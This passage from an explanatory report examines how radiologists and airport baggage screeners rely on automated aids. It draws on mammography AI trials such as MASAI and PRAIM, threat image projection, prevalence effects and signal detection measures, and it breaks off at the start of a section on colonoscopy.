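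Payment helped CAD spread. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues put the national cost of CAD at over $400 million a year.

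Laboratory results had been encouraging for cancer detection but less so for false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD. Thirty-one of these were earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 82% of the cases without cancer.

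Most marks in ordinary screening were therefore false. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, at best, CAD would help a radiologist find one more cancer in every 1,000 women, and that she would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied what happened when CAD was wrong. Twenty readers decided which women to recall from 60 cases with CAD output, and another 19 judged the same cases without it. Half of the cases showed cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that CAD was wrong on about 50% of the cancers, an unusually large share.

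Readers with CAD had significantly lower average sensitivity than those without it. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, which suggests that readers treated a missing mark as evidence that nothing was there. However, the researchers added the group without CAD later, to clarify unexpected results from the first group. They did not assign readers at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences in skill.

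An average can also hide opposite effects. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a standard analysis of an earlier data set had shown no net effect of CAD on detection. Alberdi's team reanalysed the data and found that CAD helped in some combinations of reader and case and did harm in others, depending on how sensitive the reader was and how difficult the case was.

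Later experiments support the concern about missing marks. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were significantly less likely to call a visible, noncalcified lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. *The message matters* describes laboratory research with the same pattern. Correct marks reduced the number of missed cancers, but people missed more cancers with wrong marks than without CAD.

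### CAD in American clinics

The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes how early enthusiasm for CAD faded as studies from ordinary practice appeared. In one of these studies, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007, Fenton and colleagues analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002.

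Lehman and colleagues later made a similar comparison with newer, digital mammograms. They used 625,625 examinations from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists who read them had used CAD for about four fifths of the examinations.

| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
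| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities in Fenton's study, radiologists recalled 10.1% of women before adopting CAD and 13.2% after. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, yet radiologists found almost the same number of cancers. Sensitivity also rose, but the increase could easily be due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read after adoption came from women with cancer.

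Lehman and colleagues found no such rise in false alarms, but no benefit either. Among 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 89.6% without it and 83.3% with it, a statistically significant difference. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup analysis.

The two studies suggest different kinds of error. The radiologists in Fenton's study seem to have recalled healthy women because of false marks, which is a commission error. By the time of Lehman's study, radiologists may have learned to dismiss false marks, or the software may have produced fewer of them. If CAD did lower sensitivity in the group of 107, a likely cause is omission errors, in which radiologists missed cancers that the software had not marked. This is a guess, because neither study linked the missed cancers to the software's marks.

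Both studies also compared groups that may have differed in other ways. A facility that buys CAD may change its staff or equipment around the same time. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for several patient characteristics, but could not rule out that radiologists used CAD more often for difficult mammograms. Even the comparison within the group of 107 radiologists was uneven, because they had read only 12% of their mammograms without CAD, often at a different site. There is fairly strong evidence that CAD brought no clear benefit in these clinics, but much weaker evidence that it caused radiologists to miss cancers.

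### How double reading works

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If each misses 30% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. In practice the benefit is smaller, because a cancer that is hard for one radiologist to see is usually hard for the other. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

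Two readers also raise more false alarms than one. In Germany, a consensus conference therefore discusses every case that either reader considers suspicious. At the 12 German sites in the PRAIM study, described below, conferences discussed 54,337 women and recalled 19,330 (about 36%).

Double reading takes a great deal of specialists' time, and most of the images are normal. European programmes therefore had a reason to try AI even if it found no additional cancers, because it could take over some of the second readings. American clinics with a single reader did not have this reason.

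### The Swedish MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings on the images. One radiologist read each examination with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each examination with a score of 10.

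Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, and the number of women in each group comes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

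| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support raised detection by 29% without a significant increase in false positives, and reduced the screen-reading workload by 44.2%. If workload means the number of readings, this implies that two radiologists read about 12% of the examinations in the AI group. Reading a share *h* of examinations twice and the rest once takes an average of 1 + *h* readings per examination instead of 2, a reduction of (1 − *h*) ÷ 2.

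Interval cancers matter most for judging over-trust. If radiologists had relaxed too much when reading images with low scores, more cancers should have surfaced after a normal result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The difference could be due to chance, since the ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did so.

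The improvement in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. From the rates in the table, radiologists found about 339 cancers at screening in the AI group and 264 in the other, a difference of about 75. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI support, most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found at that screening, and others might never have harmed the woman. The additional detections would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78.5% even if AI support had prevented no interval cancers.

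The evidence about the type of cancer is more reassuring. Lund University reports that the additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), although Gommers and colleagues present these figures only descriptively.

Some cancers receive low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the software version used in MASAI on Norwegian mammograms. The software gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, about one in eight of the cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found would have gone to a single reader. The Swedish results suggest that if single reading missed any cancers,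 the software helped radiologists find about as many others, or more.

### The German PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's ordinary screening programme. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from the company Vara, which also employed some of the researchers.

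Vara's software tagged about 57% of examinations as "normal" in the list of cases waiting to be read. For the 1.5% it scored as most suspicious, it prepared an alert called the safety net. Radiologists first read these images without any AI output. If a radiologist judged them unsuspicious, the alert appeared and highlighted the suspicious area, and she had to accept or reject it. The software showed nothing for the remaining examinations.

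Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. This made the groups hard to compare, because some radiologists read the "normal" cases in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did so partly because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once.

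Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis because of this. They gave the most weight to examinations that, given the pair of radiologists and the software's tag, were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
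| Women recalled per 1,000, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, unweighted | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, weighted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After weighting, radiologists with AI found 17.6% more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women. Detection was also higher with AI before weighting, but recalls were lower only after it. The researchers found no sign of remaining bias in several checks, including an analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, but this is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

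About 60% of the additional cancers, which amounted to one per 1,000 women, were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Doctors often treat it, though it may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### How radiologists responded to the alerts

The software triggered the safety net for 3,959 women in the AI group. In many cases the radiologist had already found the images suspicious, so the alert appeared for only 2,233 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown.

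Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be a slight overstatement, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of the same images.

Nobody yet knew whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Some of the women flagged may have had a cancer that the software detected and the radiologist dismissed, which would be under-reliance, while others may have been spared a needless recall.

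### How radiologists responded to "normal" tags

Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations with a "normal" tag and 67 seconds on those without one. Normal mammograms are usually quicker to read anyway, so the difference does not prove that radiologists checked the tagged examinations less carefully. The researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI.

They did report what happened to tagged examinations in both groups, because the software had processed every woman's images.

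| Examinations the software tagged "normal" | At least one reader used Vara's viewer | Neither reader did |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 12.9 | 23.3 |

If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers at the same rate as the others, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. The tag may therefore have led them to overlook about 16 cancers.

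Other explanations are possible. The numbers are small, and the gap is close to the largest that chance could plausibly produce. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a "normal" case may also have opened it in her usual viewer to enlarge it, and if she submitted her report there, the case could end up in the group without AI. Radiologists in the AI group also sent just as many tagged examinations to a consensus conference, which they probably would not have done if they had stopped looking. The difference appeared later, when 4.3% of the recalled women in the AI group had a biopsy, compared with 7.4% in the other group.

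Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias from "normal" tags may be beneficial, because a radiologist who trusts the tag is less likely to recall a healthy woman. But they designed the safety net to limit automation bias by withholding the alert until the radiologist had reached her own conclusion.

They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The AI group would have missed the 20 cancers, out of 1,679, but its weighted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a similar calculation with 30,724 Norwegian examinations, in which triage by AI would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers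 found at screening.

Both calculations assume that radiologists would read the remaining images as they do now, as does Agarwal's policy for assigning chest X-rays to a human or a machine. Radiologists might read them better, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In the German AI group, cancer was present in about 6 of every 1,000 examinations overall but in 16 of every 1,000 without a "normal" tag.

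### Why the two generations had different results

Newer software is more selective. The CAD program in the laboratory test marked 52% of the interval cancers, which is no worse than the 45% that received the top score in Norway, although the comparison is rough because the two sets of cancers were different. But CAD also marked 82% of the cases without cancer, while only about 12% of women in the Swedish AI group seem to have had a score of 10. It is much easier for a radiologist to take an alert seriously when there are 11 for each cancer than when there are thousands of marks for each additional cancer.

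Overall accuracy has also improved. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI was more accurate than radiologists in reader studies and about as accurate as the original readings in screening programmes.

The newer systems also fit into the radiologist's work differently. CAD put marks on most mammograms, and it was up to the radiologist to read the images before looking at the marks. The German safety net enforced that order and interrupted the radiologist less than once in every 100 examinations. The Swedish software affected screening even if a radiologist ignored its marks, because its score determined how many people would read the images.

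A second reader offers further protection, particularly if she cannot see the AI's result. Suppose two independent radiologists each miss a certain kind of cancer 30% of the time, but 50% of the time when they see that the software labels the image normal. Without the software, both miss it in 9% of cases. The figure rises to 15% if one of them sees the wrong label and to 25% if both do. For 59% of the women in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two readers used Vara's viewer. Radiologists in the United States usually read alone, so they lack this protection.

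But double reading can't explain the whole difference. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study of Korean screening, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. The review also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which one radiologist and AI together found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. The radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, so the software could not have influenced their initial readings.

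Study design may also explain part of the contrast. MASAI was a randomised trial, whereas Fenton and Lehman compared non-randomised groups. Baseline recall rates differed as well, at about 9% of women for the American radiologists in Lehman's study and about 2% for the Swedish radiologists in MASAI. It would therefore be risky to assume that American clinics would get the Swedish results from the same software.

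### Better overall results with over-reliance on individual images

A screening programme can find more cancers with software even if its radiologists rely on that software too much. Let *m* be the share of cancers the software marks. Let *g* be the increase in a radiologist's chance of finding a marked cancer, and *l* the decrease in her chance of finding an unmarked one. Then

change in sensitivity = *m* × *g* − (1 − *m*) × *l*.

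If *g* is 10 percentage points and *l* is 20, a missing mark does twice as much harm as a correct mark does good.

| Share of cancers marked | Gain from marked cancers | Loss from unmarked cancers | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 10 points | −5 points |
| 67% | 6.7 points | 6.7 points | 0 |
| 90% | 9 points | 2 points | +7 points |

The radiologist behaves the same way in every row, but her habits make the programme worse when the software marks half of the cancers and better when it marks 90%. With the 90% software, she is still just as likely to miss an unmarked cancer she would have found alone. In a group of 10,000 women with 60 cancers, she would find about five more of the marked cancers and miss about one more of the unmarked ones.

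The German figures could fit this pattern. Even if over-reliance explains all 16 of the cancers apparently missed among "normal" examinations, the safety net led to the diagnosis of 204, so the total detected would still be much higher than without AI. But the women who are harmed are not the ones who benefit, and a programme's detection rate alone does not show that harm.

In Dratsch's mammography experiment, radiologists did much worse when the suggestions were wrong. This is compatible with the Swedish and German results because, in a screening programme, the software's errors on cancers are a small part of the total, and its help with the other cancers can more than make up for them.

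The balance may change as radiologists get used to the software. Eisemann and colleagues point out that they collected their data while radiologists were still learning to use it. Radiologists may become complacent after several years in which almost every "normal" tag has been right. The software's accuracy may change too, since Vara updated its AI models three times during the study alone.

A programme can check whether readers trust a "normal" tag too much by counting interval cancers separately for examinations that the software tagged "normal", then comparing readers who saw the tag with readers who did not. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. If they stop running a comparison group without AI, they can still count the cancers that appear after a "normal" tag, but they will not know how many of them a radiologist working alone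 would have found.

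## Airport X-ray screening and how operators learn to read images

Unlike breast-screening programmes, which may wait a year or two to learn which cancers their readers missed, airports may never learn which weapons their staff missed. Real threats are rare, and passengers who flew with a forgotten knife seldom report it. Many airports therefore create feedback by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

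At an airport checkpoint, a screener looks at each bag's X-ray for a few seconds. She either clears the bag or sends it to secondary search, where a colleague opens it or tests it for traces of explosives.

### What screeners have to learn

An X-ray image shows everything in a bag overlapping, with organic materials in orange. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes three features that make a threat harder to find: an unusual viewing angle, overlap with other objects, and a cluttered or dense bag. For example, a pistol that is obvious from the side may look like a small dark block from the front.

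Bombs are also difficult because few people have ever seen one in an X-ray image. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, explains that an improvised bomb has an explosive charge, a detonator, a trigger and a power source, connected by wires. Screeners can learn to recognise these parts. An explosive charge on its own often looks like a harmless organic lump, and a passenger could connect it to the other parts after the checkpoint.

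Adrian Schwaninger, the psychologist who chairs CASRA, and his colleagues developed a training program called X-Ray Tutor. A trainee decides whether each bag is safe and immediately learns whether she was right. As she improves, the program gives her harder images, with less familiar angles, more overlap and more clutter.

Schwaninger's group tested screeners at two airports before training and again after three and six months of practicing about 20 minutes a week. Detection improved greatly at both airports, especially for bombs. The screeners were much worse at finding bombs than guns at first, but after several months they found both equally well. In another of the group's studies, 334 screeners did much better on a test of prohibited items after two years of training. In the group's research, trained screeners also responded faster when a bag contained a threat and detected more of the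 fictional threats inserted into X-ray images during their work.

Training mainly teaches operators what threats look like. Their ability to cope with rotation, overlap and clutter depends more on aptitude, so Schwaninger's group also designed a test for job applicants.

In a laboratory experiment, observers practised finding knives in cluttered bags and became faster and more accurate over five sessions. Their eye movements showed that they had become better at recognising a knife when they looked at it, but were not scanning the bags any more effectively. Their performance fell when the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives. A screener who trains on an outdated set of images may therefore be less prepared for a new weapon than her test results suggest.

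### Fictional threats in real bags

Threat image projection (TIP) continues screeners' training on the job. The software takes an X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb from a library and inserts it into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides, she learns that the threat was fictional. CASRA estimates that TIP raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2–4%.

Airports also use threat image projection to test their staff. European screeners need certification from their national authority. At many airports, EU rules require a screener who finds too few of the fictional threats to take remedial training and then pass an image-interpretation test before returning to screening.

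TIP is a fair test only if the inserted threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from a European airport, and the screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, lie at an odd angle or sit in an implausible place. The screeners rated 8% of the images unrealistic when the threat was inserted into a bag, but 65% when it was placed among loose items in a tray.

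Screeners at that airport found 88% of the fictional threats. They would probably find fewer real ones, since an unrealistic image is usually easier to notice. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider TIP useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on it also do better on a certification test.

### Why people miss rare threats

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people become much less accurate when the target they are looking for is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reported that making targets rarer can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

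The effect also occurs in professionals. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had American officers search five sets of images. Banned objects were common in the fourth set and rare in the others, as Hopkin explains in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The officers were better at finding these objects in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

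The rarity of each item also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players searched bags for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A screener who often sees fictional guns may still miss a kind of bomb that she almost never sees.

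### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for the extra misses. In this theory, every image gives the screener some evidence of a threat. Bags with threats give more evidence on average, but some harmless bags give just as much, since a hair dryer can look like a gun. The screener reports a threat when the evidence exceeds a threshold called her criterion. She may miss more threats because she has become worse at telling the two kinds of bag apart, or because she has raised her criterion.

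If the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of bag, then

sensitivity *d'* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion *c* = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] ÷ 2.

The hit rate is the share of threats she reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags she reports as threats. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between those centres, and a positive value means she is reluctant to report a threat.

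Suppose a screener has the following results when threats are common and when they are rare.

| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats common | 80% | 10% | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Threats rare | 60% | 3% | 0.25 | −1.88 | 2.13 | 0.81 |

The operator misses twice as many threats when they are rare, but her sensitivity is almost the same. By this measure, she can tell threats from harmless items about as well as before, but she says "threat" less often.

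Experiments mostly show this pattern. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion became stricter by an average of 1.80 standard deviations when targets were rare, a very large shift. The change in sensitivity was small enough to be due to chance, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

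The separation is less clear for baggage. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told 31 professional screeners to report threats more readily. Their *d'* fell, although the instruction should have changed only their criterion. A likely reason is that some threats are obvious and others almost invisible, which makes the curve for bags with threats wider than the other. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a measure that allows for this:

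*d*ₐ = √[2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)] × [z(hit rate) − *s* × z(false alarm rate)].

Here *s* is the width of the curve for harmless bags divided by the width of the curve for bags with threats. They recommend a value of 0.5. In the example, *d*ₐ falls from 1.88 to 1.51, so the screener seems to detect threats less well when they are rare. If only her criterion had changed, her false alarm rate at 60% hits should have been about 0.7%, not 3%. Sensitivity in baggage screening can therefore fall even when *d'* stays steady.

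### When a strict criterion makes sense

A strict criterion reduces the total number of mistakes when threats are rare. In the simpler model with equal curves, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

*c* = ln[(harmless bags ÷ bags with threats) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ *d'*.

Suppose 1% of bags contain a threat and *d'* is 2.1. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion is about 2.2. The screener then raises almost no false alarms but finds only about 13% of the threats. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0. The screener then finds 85% of the threats and sends 15% of harmless bags to secondary search.

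An airport wants something closer to the second result, but the screener's daily experience pushes her towards the first. Telling her immediately whether each answer was right may make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in experiments that gave feedback after every image, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. TIP differs because its feedback comes with inserted threats, which also make threats more common.

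### Whether inserted threats help people find real ones

Earlier experiments by Wolfe's group also suggest that brief exposure to more threats can help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, including slowing responses and searching in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and giving feedback on them, but it also increased false alarms.

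In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the inserted targets out, much as TIP does. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 test displays with a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant increase in false alarms.

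In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the test displays. The more often a letter appeared, the more its detection improved. Students got no better at detecting a letter that never appeared.

A third experiment used eye tracking, and the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students did not examine more letters before giving up, but they looked sooner at shapes that resembled the more common test letter. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common rather than from feedback alone.

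These results only partly support TIP. The students searched for simple letters, and the test displays in the first experiment raised the share of all displays that contained a target from 10% to 25%. TIP raises the share of X-ray images that show a threat to only a few per cent, which may be too little to have the same effect. The results also suggest that a TIP library with many guns and few bombs would mainly help screeners find guns.

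### How screeners respond to explosives alarms

Software can help with the bare explosives that screeners find hardest to recognise. It raises an alarm if part of the X-ray image shows what might be explosive material. Some airports use on-screen alarm resolution, in which a red frame appears around the suspicious area and the screener decides what to do. CASRA reports that most countries instead use automated decision, in which every bag that triggers an alarm goes to secondary search.

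In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) compared on-screen resolution with automated decision. They concluded that wide use of the software would improve the detection of explosives, and that airports should consider switching to automated decision.

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger tested 122 screeners on a simulated task with on-screen alarms. Hügli's summary for CASRA describes three versions of the software. The first resembled equipment in use at the time. The second raised fewer false alarms but missed more explosives. The third represented a system switched on for only a quarter of bags, chosen by risk.

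| | Equipment then in use | Fewer false alarms | Switched on for a quarter of bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives that triggered an alarm | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| Harmless bags that triggered an alarm | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Alarms that were right | about 30% | about 50% | about 30% |
| Alarms the screeners followed | 28% | 48% | 32% |

The first two versions have almost the same *d'*, about 1.9, and differ mainly in their criterion, but screeners followed the second much more often. They seem to have responded to the share of alarms that were correct rather than to the software's ability to tell explosives from other materials.

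If 30% of alarms are correct, a perfect screener follows only those 30%, so a low compliance rate is not itself a failure. The screeners with the first version followed close to 30% of alarms, but these included some false alarms, and they dismissed some correct ones. They followed correct alarms more often than false ones, so they did better than someone ignoring alarms at random. Yet they ignored about half of the correct alarms for bare explosives. CASRA calls this a strong cry-wolf effect and says the experiment by Hättenschwiler and colleagues had similar results.

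The screeners needed much less help with complete bombs. They found 79% to 88% of them, depending on the version, even though the third version flagged only 21% of explosives. They were also more confident about bombs than about bare explosives. The software was therefore most useful for the threats screeners were least confident about, but these were also the threats for which they ignored the most correct alarms.

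The cry-wolf effect may be stronger at a real checkpoint. The figures in the table imply that roughly 9% of the images in the experiment contained explosives. CASRA puts the share at airports between 1% and 2%, even with TIP and covert tests. At that rate, only about 4% to 8% of the first version's alarms would be right, and 11% to 20% of the second's.

### Searching every bag that triggers an alarm

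Because of the cry-wolf effect, less sensitive software may catch more explosives if its alarms lead to an automatic search. Screeners using the first, more sensitive version ignored about half of its correct alarms for bare explosives. They therefore caught about 43% of these explosives through alarms, and at most another 14% that the software had missed, for a total of at most about 57%. If every bag that the second version flags goes to secondary search, and the search finds the explosive, 60% are caught, not counting any that screeners find without an alarm.

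The benefit depends on the number of false alarms. CASRA considers it impractical to search 20% of all bags, but feasible to search 5% without more staff. Letting screeners resolve alarms on screen avoids most of these searches, because screeners in the experiment dismissed most false alarms. When fewer than half of alarms are correct, CASRA recommends that airports either automate the decision or tell screeners to send every alarmed bag to secondary search.

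The equipment has also improved. In 2021, CASRA reported that some newer machines detected more than 80% of explosives with false alarm rates below 10%, and expected computed tomography scanners to have even lower false alarm rates.

Automation cannot take over the whole task because explosives software does not look for guns or knives, and it misses some bombs that a screener can recognise. A misplaced frame can also distract the screener. In a later experiment at Hügli's university, screeners missed more knives when the software marked something else in the same image.

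Software that detects guns and knives may close part of this gap. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* mentioned in 2019 that airports were already testing it. The same study suggests that novices may have used an automated aid to guide their decisions, so inexperienced screeners might be more likely to follow its mistakes.

Recent research still treats screening as a task shared by people and software. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, published in January 2025, describes systems in which an inspector must still clear or reject each item. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* compares a simple danger alarm at subway checkpoints with automated decision and with four levels of advice, from "danger" to "safe". Graded advice could help a screener decide which alarms deserve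 more attention, but only if the grades are well calibrated.

### Test images for readers of medical AI

Hospitals could adapt TIP to keep readers alert to the software's mistakes. A radiologist might occasionally receive a mammogram with a known cancer and a false "normal" tag among her real cases. After she made her decision, the hospital would tell her the case was a test and remove it from the worklist.

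Hospitals can insert test cases into ordinary work. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the workload of an urban screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. The study measured the prevalence effect and did not test whether the inserted cases helped radiologists find cancer in real patients.

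The clearest benefit of test images for a hospital using AI would be measuring how often a reader accepts a false "normal" tag. The hospital knows the right answer for each test image, which it can't get from a log of how often readers agree with the AI. But it would need many test images to judge one reader. If a radiologist accepts 15 of 50 false tags, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

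Adding test cases would require only modest extra reading. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists used the AI viewer for about 155,000 examinations tagged "normal". About 1,560 added test cases would have raised the share of cancers in that group to at least 1%. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination, so one radiologist would have needed about 17 hours to read all the test cases.

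The tests are much less certain to improve care. Becker's results suggest that readers would get better only at finding cancers similar to the inserted ones. The most useful test images would therefore show cancers that the software tends to miss, but a hospital may not know which cancers those are. Mammograms that the software tagged "normal" before an interval cancer was diagnosed would be a good source, if the cancer is visible on them.

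Test images could also make readers trust the software too little. If radiologists see many false "normal" tags, they may conclude that the tags are less reliable than they are, and recall more healthy women. Telling them how many of the mistakes are artificial might limit this, but would also remind them that real missed cancers are very rare. A fair trial would compare readers who receive test images with readers who use the same software without them, and count both the additional cancers found in real patients and the additional false alarms.

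## Colonoscopy and the loss of skill after working with AI

Regular use of a classifier may also change how well people work without it. Much of the clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist guides a camera on a flexible tube through a patient's large bowel. The endoscopist looks for cancers and for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer if not removed.

The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate:

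adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which she found at least one adenoma ÷ all her colonoscopies.

A higher adenoma detection rate is associated with better cancer prevention. Guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%, as Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) note in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. The rate is the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, so an endoscopist who finds one of a patient's four adenomas scores as well as one who finds all four.

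Detection software analyses the live video, mainly while the endoscopist slowly withdraws the camera. A neural network draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining), and some systems also sound a tone. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so the endoscopist still has to steer the camera to bring polyps hidden behind folds of bowel into view.

### Detection without AI at four Polish centres

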